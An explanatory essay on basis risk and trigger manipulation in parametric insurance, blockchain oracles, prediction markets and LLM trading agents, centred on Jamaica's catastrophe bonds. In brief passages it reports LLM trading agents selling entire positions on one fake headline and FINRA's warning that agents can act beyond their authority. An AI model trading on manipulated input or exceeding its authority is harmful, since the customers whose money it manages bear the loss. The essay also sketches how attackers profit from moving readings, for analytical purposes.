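# Basis risk and trigger manipulation when autonomous agents act on measured proxies

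## Proxies, triggers and the agents that act on them

Basis risk and trigger manipulation can both lead an automated system to take the wrong action while following its instructions. Both arise when a system responds to a measurement because the outcome that matters is slow, expensive or impossible to observe directly. For example, an insurer pays for a storm based on air pressure, a lending program sells a borrower's collateral based on a quoted price, and a trading agent sells shares because of a headline. Basis risk is the risk that a correct measurement doesn't match the outcome it stands for. Trigger manipulation occurs when someone changes the measurement, or the thing it measures, to cause or prevent the action.

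The *target* is the state of the world that should prompt the action, such as actual storm damage. The *proxy* is the quantity measured in its place, such as the storm's central air pressure; insurers call it an index. The *trigger* is the rule that turns a value of the proxy into an action, such as paying if the pressure falls below a certain level. A *miss* occurs when the target event happens but the trigger does not fire, and a *false trigger* occurs when the trigger fires but the target event has not happened.

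### From snowfall to payment

Parametric insurance shows these parts clearly. It pays when a measured index meets agreed terms, without anyone assessing the loss, whereas an ordinary policy reimburses the loss an adjuster has established. *Parametric insurance* (Provines, 2025), a paper for the actuarial firm Milliman, gives the example of a city that buys cover against heavy snow. The policy pays according to the total snowfall at the city's official weather station in any 72-hour period. It pays nothing for up to 19 inches, $500,000 for 20 to 30 inches, $1 million for 30 to 40 inches, and the maximum of $2 million for anything deeper.

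The city cares about what it spends on overtime, extra ploughs and salt to clear the snow. Twenty-five inches of dry powder over a quiet weekend might cost less to clear than eighteen inches of wet snow that freezes on a Monday morning, yet the city receives half a million dollars for the powder and nothing for the wet snow.

The instrument, or the person who reads it, comes next. The station measures snow depth at one spot, where wind can blow the snow away. An observer can misread the scale, and someone with an interest in the payment can add or remove snow.

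The station then publishes its figure, and the insurer has to receive it intact. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025), which compares modern data services with the oracle at Delphi, says the recipient should be able to identify and verify the figure's source, tell whether anyone altered it on the way, and get it when it matters.

Somebody also has to combine the readings. For the snow policy this only means adding up hourly readings, but even that has consequences, since a storm that drops 22 inches evenly over four days never reaches 20 inches in three. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* points out that in systems with several reporters, some copy what the others have sent. Ten reports may then carry no more information than one.

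The rule converts the total into money. Small flaws in its wording matter because nobody exercises judgement afterwards. In the snow policy's scale of payments, a storm of exactly 30 inches falls into two bands, one paying twice as much as the other, and a storm of 19.5 inches falls into none. A real contract would have to fix both flaws, but its payments would still change in steps. Near a step, a fraction of an inch changes the payment by half a million dollars or more, so an honest error does the most damage there and interference is most profitable.

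An action taken on a wrong measurement can sometimes be reversed. If the station corrects its figure a week later, the insurer and the city can argue about repayment, and a court can settle the dispute. Payments on a public blockchain have no such stage. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and programs stored on it, called smart contracts, move money automatically. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts a mistaken query to a weather website, which does little harm, with a mistaken blockchain transaction, which is final. Smart contracts also run on whatever data they receive, true or not, and according to *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020), nobody can correct that data retroactively. The victim's main hope is that the recipient returns the money.

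### Three causes of a wrong action

When an action turns out wrong, the proxy may have failed to track the target, the instrument may have been faulty, or somebody may have interfered. The reading alone is often not enough to tell which. In soil carbon measurement, a single physical effect can produce more than one of these errors. Carbon markets pay landowners for storing carbon in soil, and the buyer cannot independently check the measurement. According to *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026), moisture alters the light spectrum from which instruments estimate carbon, so drying a site can make it look richer in carbon than it is.

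Suppose the estimate is too high. One possible cause is a dry summer that made the spectrum a poor guide to carbon that year, even though the instrument recorded it correctly. This is *basis risk*, the risk that a correctly measured proxy diverges from the target, so that the action does not fit the outcome. Jamaica experienced it with a catastrophe bond that pays according to hurricanes' air pressure. Another possible cause is an ordinary instrument fault, such as a sensor that drifted out of calibration and recorded the wrong spectrum. The landowner might also have dried the plot before the inspection. That would be *trigger manipulation*, which is deliberately changing a reading, or what it measures, to cause or prevent the action. The suspected tampering with a Paris temperature sensor that decided weather bets would be another example.

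The landowner's trick works even though every sensor on the dried plot functions properly and no one alters the readings. If drying shifts all the readings by the same amount, the data look the same as they would after a genuine rise in carbon. Only sensors that respond to moisture by different amounts can reveal the difference. So basis risk and manipulation sometimes differ only in a person's intentions, which cannot be determined from the data.

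The distinction is still worth drawing because the remedies differ. Regular calibration deals with drift. A correction for moisture deals with the dry summer and also stops this landowner. Unlike the weather, however, the landowner then has good reason to look for another condition that the instrument confuses with carbon.

### Loans and bets that depend on a reading

Blockchain lending works on the same plan, with a price in place of the snow. The lending program cannot look the price up for itself. Every computer on the network has to repeat each computation and reach the same result, and a call to an outside website, as Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, explains, would return different answers at different times. An *oracle* fills the gap. It is a service that supplies outside facts, such as prices or results, to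 a program on a blockchain. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) describes the routine: the oracle collects raw quotes from exchanges and price aggregators, cleans and combines them, writes the result to the chain, and refreshes it under preset rules. ("DeFi", decentralised finance, means financial services that run as smart contracts.)

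In a hypothetical loan, a borrower deposits ten tokens that trade at $200 each and borrows $1,400 against them. The terms allow a forced sale, called *liquidation*, once the debt exceeds 80 percent of the collateral's reported value, which happens when the reported price drops below $175 per token. Anyone may then repay some or all of the debt and take collateral in exchange, at a discount. Liquidation protects the lenders, who usually have no other claim on a borrower they cannot identify.

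The target here is the price the tokens would sell for, and the proxy is the price the oracle reports. If the oracle reports $170 while buyers everywhere else still pay $200, the borrower loses sound collateral at a discount. If it still reports $200 after the market has fallen to $120, nobody can liquidate the loan, and the lenders hold $1,200 of tokens against a debt of $1,400. Such gaps can arise even when the software works correctly. *Ormer* (2024), a proposal for a more robust price oracle, starts from the fact that any single exchange has limited liquidity, so a fairly modest trade can push its price away from the wider market price.

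Prediction markets pay out on whether an event happens rather than on a price. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 63 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 63 percent. Someone must then decide whether the event happened. At Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, staff check the outcome against sources fixed in advance, such as official statistics or league results, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and relies on an oracle named UMA. Kota explains that a proposer puts up a bond behind an answer, which stands unless somebody disputes it within a period that ranges from two hours to two days. Disputed answers can go to a vote of UMA token holders.

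*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions and separates three steps that the word "resolved" can make sound like one. Resolution selects the accepted outcome, settlement makes the payout enforceable against the money locked in the contract, and redemption is when the holder collects the payout. The distinction may not matter to a trader who only wants the final answer, but an objection has to come during resolution to have much effect.

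The proxy in such a market is defined by the sources, deadlines and edge cases named in its rules, not by its title, and these details can change along the way. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators. In 1,426 of 1,711 matched pairs of a clarification and an oracle request, the clarification arrived after the request was made and before anyone had proposed an answer. Someone who bought based on the title may therefore find that the contract settles on something slightly different. Disputes are rare, at 1,604 against 159,447 proposals, or about one in a hundred. The count alone cannot show whether this is because the answers are nearly always right or because objecting is seldom worth the bond.

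### Why people accept proxies, and who pays for the errors

Direct assessment is slow and invites disputes. Provines puts speed first among the advantages of parametric cover. The money typically arrives within days, without loss adjustment or proof of costs, and the city may spend it on things that ordinary policies often exclude, such as evacuation or lost revenue. The payout does not depend on the size of the loss, so the two sides have no need to agree on it. Kota describes a similar trade-off among oracles, where automated feeds are fast and cheap but handle ambiguous questions badly, and human arbitration handles them better but is slower and more expensive. For a loan whose collateral can halve in value overnight, a careful human valuation might come too late to be useful.

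Who loses from an error depends on the contract and the kind of error. When the snow policy pays for a storm that cost little, the city keeps a surplus at the insurer's expense, which is why Provines regards this kind of mismatch as mostly benign for the buyer. A missed payout is much worse for the city, which runs short of cash in the week it needs it. In lending, a false liquidation moves wealth from the borrower to whoever bought the collateral cheaply, and a missed liquidation leaves the lenders with the loss. A wrongly resolved prediction market pays the whole stake to the side that should have lost. Nearly every error benefits someone, and the amount that person stands to gain is roughly the most that manipulation is worth.

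### When an AI agent does the reading

In all of these systems, people wrote the trigger down beforehand, and others can inspect it. Provines recommends running a proposed trigger against past events to see when it would have paid. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) has no trigger this definite to test. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes LLM trading agents as autonomous systems that use a model's reasoning for tasks such as predicting markets, choosing portfolios and assessing risk. Unlike conventional trading algorithms, they adapt and can interpret language in context. The model determines much that a fixed rule would settle in advance, such as what a piece of text means, which sources to consult, and how much to buy or sell. Algithami notes that the output can also vary between runs on identical input. The agent's trigger is therefore a tendency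 that one can only estimate by repeated trials.

This flexibility could be a protection, because an agent can in principle notice that a reported price is absurd and check other sources before it acts. A scale of snowfall payments allows no such check. But agents may not do this in practice. In Wang and Saxena's tests, three models sold an entire position on the basis of one fake headline.

Agents of this sort reached ordinary investors during 2026. The US brokerage Robinhood let customers connect outside agents to their accounts in May. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did the same in June (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts*, 2026). By September, the German broker Scalable Capital had also opened its platform, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The article also carried a warning from FINRA, the US brokerage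 industry's self-regulator, that trading agents can act beyond their authority. On 29 September, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app for people with no technical knowledge. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers, but the company promised the service "soon" to eligible US customers.

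Actual use is much smaller, though it has grown quickly. Robinhood (2026) counted more than 150,000 agentic accounts by late September and almost 30 million tool uses a day, or around 200 per account. Roberts reports these tool uses as transactions, but a tool use may be only a price lookup, so the figure is a poor measure of trading. A month later, customers held over $250 million in these accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. The whole platform held nearly $400 billion, so agents managed about 0.06% of the total.

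The data that agents read matters as much as the number of agents. Robinhood gives them dozens of market data sources by default and sells more by subscription, including weather forecasts for spotting supply disruptions and an $8-a-month service that tracks emerging "narratives" about stocks in social media chatter. Each source is a proxy for what a share is worth, and chatter is presumably the easiest for an outsider to manipulate. A planned feature, Loops, turns a customer's strategy into a standing instruction, such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions are met. The instruction acts as a trigger written in plain English, and the model judges whether the conditions are met.

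The agent can reach only the money in its own account, and by default the customer approves each trade. But one of Robinhood's examples is a strategy that runs overnight while the customer sleeps, which would be hard to do if the customer had to approve each trade. Roberts writes that it is legally unclear who would bear the loss from a bad reading. Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend.

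## Basis risk: a correct reading and a wrong outcome

An insurer can receive an accurate reading, follow the contract exactly and still pay the policyholder less than they lost. Insurers can measure this basis risk by comparing the policyholder's loss S with the contract's payout Y. If S − Y is positive, the policyholder bears the difference, and if it is negative, the insurer has overpaid.

The gap between loss and payment depends on whether the trigger fires (Niakh, 2026, *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices*). If it fires, the policyholder bears only the part of the loss that the payment doesn't cover, but if it doesn't fire, the policyholder bears the whole loss. Adjusting the size of the payment therefore doesn't help a policyholder whose loss didn't set off the trigger.

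### Counting the errors

Suppose a hypothetical record covers 1,000 farm-seasons, each of which is one farm over one growing season. The crop fails in 100 of them, and a rainfall index triggers in 120, including 70 of the 100 failed seasons.

| | Index fires | Index does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop fails | 70 | 30 (misses) | 100 |
| Crop survives | 50 (false triggers) | 850 | 900 |
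| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The insurer does not pay in 30 of the 100 crop failures, and it pays in 50 of the 900 good seasons, or 5.6 percent. Of the 120 payments, 70 (58 percent) go to farms that lost their crop. Overall accuracy would hide most of this. The index gives the right result in 92 percent of seasons, but an index that never triggered a payment would be right in 90 percent.

The share of payments that are deserved is low mainly because failures are rare. A small percentage of 900 good seasons produces nearly as many payments as a large percentage of 100 bad ones. The same arithmetic applies to any trigger for a rare event, including one that makes an agent sell stock on bad news.

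Suppose that every failure costs $1,000 and every payment is $1,000. Maier and Scherer (2025) list metrics that earlier researchers have proposed for comparing S with Y. One is the mean squared error, E[(S − Y)²], which is 80,000 here and corresponds to a typical error of $283 per season. Another is the relative residual variance, Var(S − Y)/Var(S), the share of the variance in losses that remains after the payouts. Here it is 0.88, so an index that catches 70 percent of failures removes only 12 percent of the variance, because payments made when no failure occurred add variation. Reducing each payment to about $550 would lower the remaining share to 0.65.

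Maier and Scherer also list expected expenses, Σ Cᵢⱼ P(i, j), where i records whether there was a loss, j records whether there was a payout, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost the designer assigns to that combination. This makes the trade-off between misses and false triggers explicit. For example, a more sensitive trigger might catch ten of the missed failures but add 40 false triggers. That change is worth making if a miss is five times as bad as a false trigger, but not if it is only three times as bad.

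Squared error and variance treat a farmer's shortfall and an insurer's overpayment alike. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, would replace such single-number measures with two distributions, one for shortfalls and one for overpayments, each showing how large a gap to expect once in ten years, once in fifty, and so on. That seems more useful to a buyer, because a farmer may cope with being $200 short every few years but lose the farm over one large shortfall.

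### Place, time and design

A mismatch of place arises when the measurement is taken in one spot and the loss occurs in another. *Overcoming Basis Risk in Parametric Insurance* (2021) treats this as the most common source of basis risk and gives the example of a farm that floods while the measurement site records little rain. The most direct remedy is to move the instrument to where the loss would occur. Avanzi, Falden and Steffensen (2025), in *When Indemnity Insurance Fails*, describe FloodFlash, a flood policy that pays according to the water depth at a device on the insured building. In the United States, the customer must also prove some damage before FloodFlash pays. This requirement prevents false triggers, but it doesn't help an owner whose ground floor is ruined by water that stayed just below the threshold.

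The measurement period can also create basis risk, even at a single location. The snow policy's 72-hour total can miss a slow storm, and a seasonal rainfall total could look normal even though no rain fell in the weeks when the crop needed it most.

Design mismatches come from what the index leaves out or weighs wrongly. An index based on a hurricane's air pressure, for example, leaves out rainfall and the value of the buildings in the storm's path. Malawi received a drought payment only after a review of the crop assumptions behind its index. Niakh examines a subtler version with loss data from German solar farms. A tradable contract needs one index for all the farms, although each farm responds differently to sun and cloud. Simply averaging the farms' separate estimates tilts the common index towards farms with stable local weather, which need the protection least. Niakh uses a corrected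 average instead. In his tests, a measure of misfit fell from 2.23 to 1.74 as the pool grew from 50 farms to 121, so a larger and more varied group need not mean a worse index.

All these errors can arise when the reading is right and nobody has interfered, unlike instrument faults and manipulation. Goodhart's law is harder to distinguish from basis risk. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. "Target" here means a goal that people have a reason to reach, not the state of the world behind a trigger. Basis risk doesn't require anyone to react to the measure. A contract on a hurricane's air pressure would mismatch the damage just as often if nobody knew the contract existed, because the hurricane doesn't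 respond to it.

Goodhart's law also covers more than manipulation, since people can weaken a measure without tampering with anything. In the soil carbon market, for instance, landowners might enrol their driest plots because those look richest in carbon, and the average reading would then overstate the carbon. Such incentives affect how far past data can be relied on to test a measure. A long record of rainfall and harvests is a fair guide to a rainfall index's future errors, at least while the climate and the crops stay similar, but a record of how well a token's quoted price matched its value is a much poorer guide once a lending program gives people a reason to move the quote.

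Some weather indices can be manipulated even though their readings are public. Anyone who can reach a thermometer can warm it, although nobody can lower the pressure in the eye of a hurricane. Niakh therefore goes too far in calling a weather index "immune to manipulation" on the grounds that it depends only on publicly observable quantities.

### Cover that makes the worst season worse

Insurance normally helps most in the worst case, but with basis risk the worst case is a loss with no payout and a premium already spent. The economist Daniel Clarke built a theory of rational demand for index insurance on this observation in 2016, and Maier and Scherer (2026) model the same outcome in *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance*. If a loss occurs and the index doesn't trigger a payout, the buyer has initial wealth minus the loss and the premium, which is less than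 an uninsured person would have.

Suppose a farmer in the 1,000 farm-seasons example earns $2,000 in a good season and $1,000 when the crop fails. The index triggers a payment in 12 percent of seasons, so a policy that pays $1,000 costs the insurer an average of $120 per season. Expenses and profit bring the premium to $150.

| Outcome | Seasons per 1,000 | Income without cover | Income with cover |
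|---|---|---|---|
| Good season, no payment | 850 | $2,000 | $1,850 |
| Good season, payment | 50 | $2,000 | $2,850 |
| Crop failure, payment | 70 | $1,000 | $1,850 |
| Crop failure, no payment | 30 | $1,000 | $850 |

The policy cuts the number of disastrous seasons from 100 to 30 but makes each remaining one worse. A farmer who cared only about the worst possible outcome would refuse it at any price above zero.

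Less extreme farmers would buy some cover, and the amount first rises with caution and then falls. Economists measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for a person who cares only about average income and higher for one who fears bad outcomes more. With the figures above, a farmer with a coefficient of 0.5 buys nothing. The best choice is to cover about 22 percent of the loss at a coefficient of 1 and about 48 percent at 5, but only 28 percent at 10 and 14 percent at 20. Clarke's general result is that demand follows this pattern when the premium exceeds the expected payout. Demand for ordinary indemnity insurance, which reimburses the assessed loss, has no such decline. At the same 25 percent markup, the farmer with a coefficient of 1 would insure about 57 percent of the loss, and more cautious farmers would insure more.

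Low sales of index insurance therefore don't prove that farmers misunderstand or distrust it. The poorest may have the best reason to refuse it, because they can least afford to lose both the crop and the premium. Reducing the 30 misses would change that, but explaining the product better wouldn't.

Avanzi and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion by considering what a household can afford. They compare a parametric policy that pays a fixed amount per disaster with an indemnity policy that covers losses above a deductible. In high-risk areas, a household on a tight budget can afford the indemnity policy only with a deductible so large that it hardly protects them, while the parametric policy pays something after every disaster, even if the amount is small. The parametric policy can then leave the household better off. This advantage disappears once the budget is large enough for both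 policies to work as intended.

Their model, however, assumes that both policies have the same trigger. The fixed payment may be too small or too large, but it always arrives when there is a loss, which rules out the outcome Clarke's argument depends on. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a crude payment is tolerable if the trigger is reliable, and easier to defend than a finely adjusted payment with an unreliable trigger.

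### How large the payment should be

Once the trigger fires, the contract still has to set an amount. Maier and Scherer let the designer decide how much worse a shortfall is than an overpayment. The weight α, between 0 and 1, applies to shortfalls, and 1 − α applies to overpayments. The best payment scheme minimises

E[(α(S − Y)₊)² + ((1 − α)(S − Y)₋)²],

where (S − Y)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the payout and (S − Y)₋ is the amount by which the payout exceeds the loss. Only one of them can be above zero at a time.

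The solution is a conditional expectile of the loss. An ordinary average is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from a set of values. An expectile is defined the same way, except that squared distances to values above it and below it are weighted differently. It is "conditional" because it is calculated only from the losses that occur when the trigger fires or, if the payment varies with the index, from the losses that occur at each particular reading. The level of the expectile is γ = α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). When α = ½, the expectile is the ordinary average of those losses.

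In the farm example, the trigger fires in 70 seasons with a $1,000 loss and 50 with none. The best fixed payment is therefore

$1,000 × 70α² / (70α² + 50(1 − α)²).

Equal weights give a payment of $583, the average loss across the 120 payments. If α is ⅔, so that a shortfall has twice the weight of an overpayment, the payment rises to $848. If α is ⅓, it drops to $259. The payment approaches the largest possible loss as α approaches 1 and the smallest as α approaches 0.

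No value of α helps the farmers in the 30 missed seasons, though, because the formula sets payments only for seasons in which the trigger fires. A higher α hurts them slightly because it raises the payment and therefore the premium, which they pay every season.

This side effect is central to how Maier and Scherer choose the weight in their 2026 paper. An insurer usually doesn't know a customer's α, and the customer would struggle to state it because it applies to squared dollars. Maier and Scherer instead look for the α that gives the highest expected utility after losses, payouts and premiums. At the best weight, the benefit of a slightly larger payment when the trigger fires equals the harm from a slightly higher premium when it doesn't. They show that there is at most one such weight for a fixed payment. If there is none, the buyer should compare the contract with having no insurance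 or with full indemnity cover.

### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Two hurricanes within 16 months produced opposite results under the same parametric trigger. A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The World Bank (2024) issued a $150 million catastrophe bond to insure Jamaica through the hurricane seasons of 2024 to 2027. Investors received a risk margin of 7 percent a year. Jamaica's finance minister said the bond's purpose was to cover "a direct hit by a high intensity hurricane".

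The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a trigger that divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes. Each box has its own threshold for central air pressure, which falls as a hurricane grows stronger. If a storm's track crosses a box while its central pressure is at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica gets at least 30 percent of the principal, or $45 million. The payment rises with the storm's intensity, up to the full $150 million, regardless of how much damage the storm causes.

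Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in early July 2024. Its central pressure was 959 millibars and rising around the closest approach, according to *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an article by the trade news site Artemis. Artemis traced the track through two of the bond's boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, so the storm was too weak for both. A neighbouring box to the north had a threshold of 960. Plenum, one of the bond's investors, counted six boxes and agreed that the pressure was too high in all of them, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

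Estimates of how narrowly Beryl missed the trigger also vary. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that a track 15 kilometres further north or a pressure 10 millibars lower would have produced a payment. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win*, Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's puts the margin at only one or two millibars. Meenan's figure fits the thresholds that Artemis reports for the boxes on the track. By either estimate, a modest change in the storm's path would have brought Jamaica at least $45 million.

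The damage came to about $200 million, or 1.1 percent of GDP. Meenan, of the Centre for Disaster Protection in London, puts the government's share of the cost at between $85 million and $200 million. The government received nearly $27 million from CCRIF, a regional fund that sells parametric insurance to Caribbean states. It also had its own reserve funds, and it could have borrowed $207 million through an Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) credit line, which it apparently didn't use.

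Ahmed and Rambarran (2024) argued in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* that the trigger was badly designed. They wrote for the V20, a group of finance ministers from climate-vulnerable countries. They said rigid thresholds protect investors at the country's expense. Jamaica was paying $10.5 million a year for the cover. They also said a grid of small boxes can miss a storm that does widespread damage but isn't intense enough in any one box to trigger a payout. They proposed combining the measured trigger with a softer one, such as an official declaration of emergency.

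Meenan replies that Beryl wasn't a basis-risk event. The modellers expected the bond to pay in 2.34 percent of years, or about once in 42, while Beryl was roughly Jamaica's fifth most damaging storm in 25 years. By that rough count, storms at least as costly as Beryl arrive about every five years, and Jamaica had other instruments for those. He adds that the finance ministry never expected every storm to trigger every instrument, and that the other sources could cover the government's costs. World Bank officials told Fortune that "the parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print", and that bonds that pay more often cost more.

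The comparison of frequencies is the best of these arguments. Twenty-five years is a short record, but the gap between once in five years and once in 42 is wide. The ministry's statement came after the storm, so it is weaker evidence of what the government had expected. Jamaica had other money available, which shows that its overall plan worked but not whether this trigger did.

But the near miss Meenan describes creates a difficulty for his case. If Beryl had passed 15 kilometres further north, Jamaica would have received at least $45 million. The damage would presumably have been greater, but perhaps still far from a once-in-42-years disaster, in which case the payment would have been a false trigger by his standard. Such cases are likely near the edge of a box because the payout jumps from nothing to 30 percent there. Graduated payouts that start lower would make the jump smaller. Beryl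 counts as a trigger failure only if the target is hurricane damage in general. Jamaica bought this bond to cover rare, extreme damage, and for that purpose non-payment was correct, though only narrowly.

The bond's price also complicates the defence. Artemis reported a modelled expected loss of 1.5 percent a year, or $2.25 million, on a bond that cost Jamaica $10.5 million a year. The country was paying over four times the expected payout, a much larger markup than the 25 percent in the farm example. That can still make sense for a government that would otherwise need to borrow during a catastrophe, but it makes a failure to pay after a disaster harder to justify.

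The bond was designed for storms like Hurricane Melissa. Melissa struck southwestern Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with a central pressure of 892 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). That was nearly 50 millibars below the lower of the two thresholds that Beryl had missed. The World Bank (2025) announced on 7 November that an independent calculation agent had confirmed a full payout of $150 million.

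| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | 959 mb at closest approach | 892 mb at landfall |
| Estimated damage | about $200 million | $8.8 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | nothing | $150 million |
| CCRIF insurance | about $27 million | about $92 million |
| IDB credit available | $207 million | $300 million |

CCRIF's hurricane policy pays according to modeled losses from wind and storm surge, not the bond's grid. CCRIF paid $70.8 million after Melissa (Insurance Journal, 2025), and a second payment brought the total to $91.9 million. It made both payments within 14 days. The IDB puts the money available to the government at $662 million, including $37 million from national reserves and up to $84 million of World Bank credit. More than half of the $662 million was credit. The International Monetary Fund approved another $415 million in January 2026,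 according to the IDB's *Jamaica After Hurricane Melissa*.

The formula S − Y is only useful if S is the loss that the contract promises to cover. For a bond with a limit of $150 million, that cannot be all the damage from a major hurricane. If S were the whole country's losses, the gap would be about $200 million for Beryl and more than $8.6 billion for Melissa, and the bond would appear to have done far worse in Melissa, which people in the industry regard as its success.

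Melissa also shows how an instrument error differs from basis risk. The Weather Network's *305 km/h*, which covers the hurricane centre's final report on the storm, gives the landfall pressure as 897 millibars, five higher than the reading on the day. Melissa was so strong that the revision made no difference, but a correction of that size could have decided the outcome for a storm near a threshold. However, Artemis understood that the bond uses the early track data, so later corrections probably wouldn't count. Using early data allows faster payment but means relying on a less accurate reading.

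Jamaica bought a new bond in May 2026, with $200 million of cover and another 19-box grid. According to the World Bank, the modelled chance of a payout is now 3.86 percent a year, or about once in 26 years, and the expected loss is 2.48 percent. The risk margin fell slightly, to 6.75 percent. So Jamaica now pays less than three times the expected payout for a bond that should pay out more often, which is roughly what the V20 had wanted. The World Bank's point about price may still hold, because market conditions can change between issues and a different firm modelled the risk this time.

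A country could in principle avoid the problem by insuring its actual losses. Jean-Louis Monnier of Swiss Re, which helped to structure the bond, generally prefers that approach where it is possible. But governments usually lack detailed records of uninsured homes and informal property, he told Snape in *Jamaica's $150 million payout rekindles parametric concerns, but ILS market holds firm*. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You suggests a more modest improvement. She would show buyers how the trigger would behave across many plausible storms and where the payout would differ from the loss. A map of storms like Beryl that would pay nothing might have prevented much of the later argument.

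### Distance, severity and who benefits from averages

Artemis' *Basis risk a manageable, programmable feature of parametric triggers* reports that Hang Gao and colleagues simulated portfolios of weather contracts to study which features of a contract cause the most basis risk in general, which two hurricanes can't show. Their main variable was the distance between the insured site and the weather station, divided by the radius of the area that the storm affects. Basis risk at first rises with this ratio, because a storm becomes more likely to hit one place and not the other, but it falls beyond a certain point. A plausible reason for the fall is that a small storm seldom hits either place, though a farmer whom it did hit could still go unpaid.

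The severity of the storm had no significant effect once it had passed the trigger threshold. Gao's team concluded that poor spatial alignment is a bigger problem than extreme weather. This fits Beryl, which missed the trigger because of its path as much as its strength. However, the simulation treats each insured property as a single point, whereas a country covers an area.

Assa's results also limit the claim about severity. He simulated frost losses in three regions under a contract whose average payout equals the average loss but whose individual payments are capped. Over short and moderate periods, the policyholder comes out ahead. In disasters that occur once in several decades or less often, losses exceed the cap and the policyholder bears the excess. Severity may therefore have little effect on whether the right people get paid but a large effect on how much of their loss the payment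 covers.

*Quantifying spatial basis risk for weather index insurance* compares insurance payouts at nearby places with the distance between them and their differences in altitude, latitude and longitude. These geographical factors predict payouts poorly, although altitude has a persistent effect on heat risk. The best predictor of a payout in one place is a payout at a place nearby. A designer would therefore do better to compare past payouts at several stations than to pick the closest station on a map. That comparison still measures only how well two indices agree, and a farmer needs to know how well the index agrees with the harvest.

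Gao's team also found that basis risk shrinks towards zero across a portfolio as the number of independent contracts grows, because overpayments on some offset shortfalls on others. This benefits the insurer. In the farm example, the misses total $30,000 and the false triggers $50,000, so the insurer's net error is $20,000 on 1,000 contracts. The farmers still experience 80 separate errors, and one who received an undeserved $1,000 has no obligation to share it with one who wrongly got nothing. Niakh and colleagues had earlier proposed such sharing within a group of energy producers, who would redistribute the remaining gaps among themselves after the payouts. The scheme relies on the members' errors being largely independent, because a shared trigger that misses a widespread loss leaves all of them short at the same time.

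## Tampering with sensors and reported facts

Unlike error, trigger manipulation is deliberate, whether it alters a reading or the thing being measured. A technician who accidentally knocks over a rain gauge and a farmer who does it to collect insurance leave the same false record, but the farmer picks the gauge and the week that pay best. Past error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often manipulation will happen.

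*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on settling prediction markets, also separates manipulation from benign errors, but defines manipulation more narrowly, as an attempt to induce an incorrect settlement. This definition excludes a gambler who starts a real fire to win a bet on fires, since the bet settles correctly.

Someone can interfere at four points. A city that wants a payout from the snow policy, for example, could change the world itself by running snow cannons around the official station until the snow there was actually deeper. It could tamper with the instrument by shoveling snow onto the measuring board. It could pay the observer, who is the reporter in this case, to write down 21 inches instead of 19. Or it could attack the channel that carries the report by altering the figure between the station and the insurer.

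Whether an action counts as changing the world or attacking the instrument depends on what the contract covers. A rain gauge with a pan over it still works and correctly records that no rain fell into it. But the contract covers rain over a whole district, which the pan doesn't change, so covering the gauge counts as an attack on the instrument. Warming the air around a thermometer does too, for the same reason.

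### When an attack pays

Someone who cares only about money will attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost of moving the reading plus the expected penalty:

B(q − r) > C + πF

B is what the attacker receives if the action happens. The chance that it happens is q with the attack and r without it. C is the cost of moving the reading, π is the chance of being caught and punished, and F is the attacker's loss from the punishment, including any money they have to give back.

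Prediction markets change the left-hand side a little, because the attacker can choose whether to bet. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* describes an attacker who buys cheap tokens for an unlikely outcome, pushes the settlement towards that outcome, and redeems the tokens at full value. If the attacker buys N tokens at price p and each pays $1 with probability q, the expected gain is N(q − p).

Suppose an attacker buys 20,000 tokens at 5 cents each, and each token pays $1 if tampering works and nothing if it fails. With a 50 percent chance of success, the expected gain is $9,000. If the tampering costs $500 and carries a 10 percent chance of a $50,000 penalty, the attacker makes $3,500 on average. Doubling the chance of the penalty to 20 percent turns that into an average loss of $1,500.

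The attacker's gain depends on how large a position they can build before the price moves, and on how sharply the payment changes at the threshold. Success depends on how far the reading has to move and how long it has to stay there. A few minutes of false readings are enough to change a day's highest temperature, but changing a two-month rainfall total requires interfering with measurements of many storms. The size and duration of the change also affect the cost of the attack, as do access to the instrument, the number of instruments that determine the payment, and the number of helpers. The expected penalty depends on whether anyone notices the tampering, whether they can tell who did it, and whether a court can reach that person.

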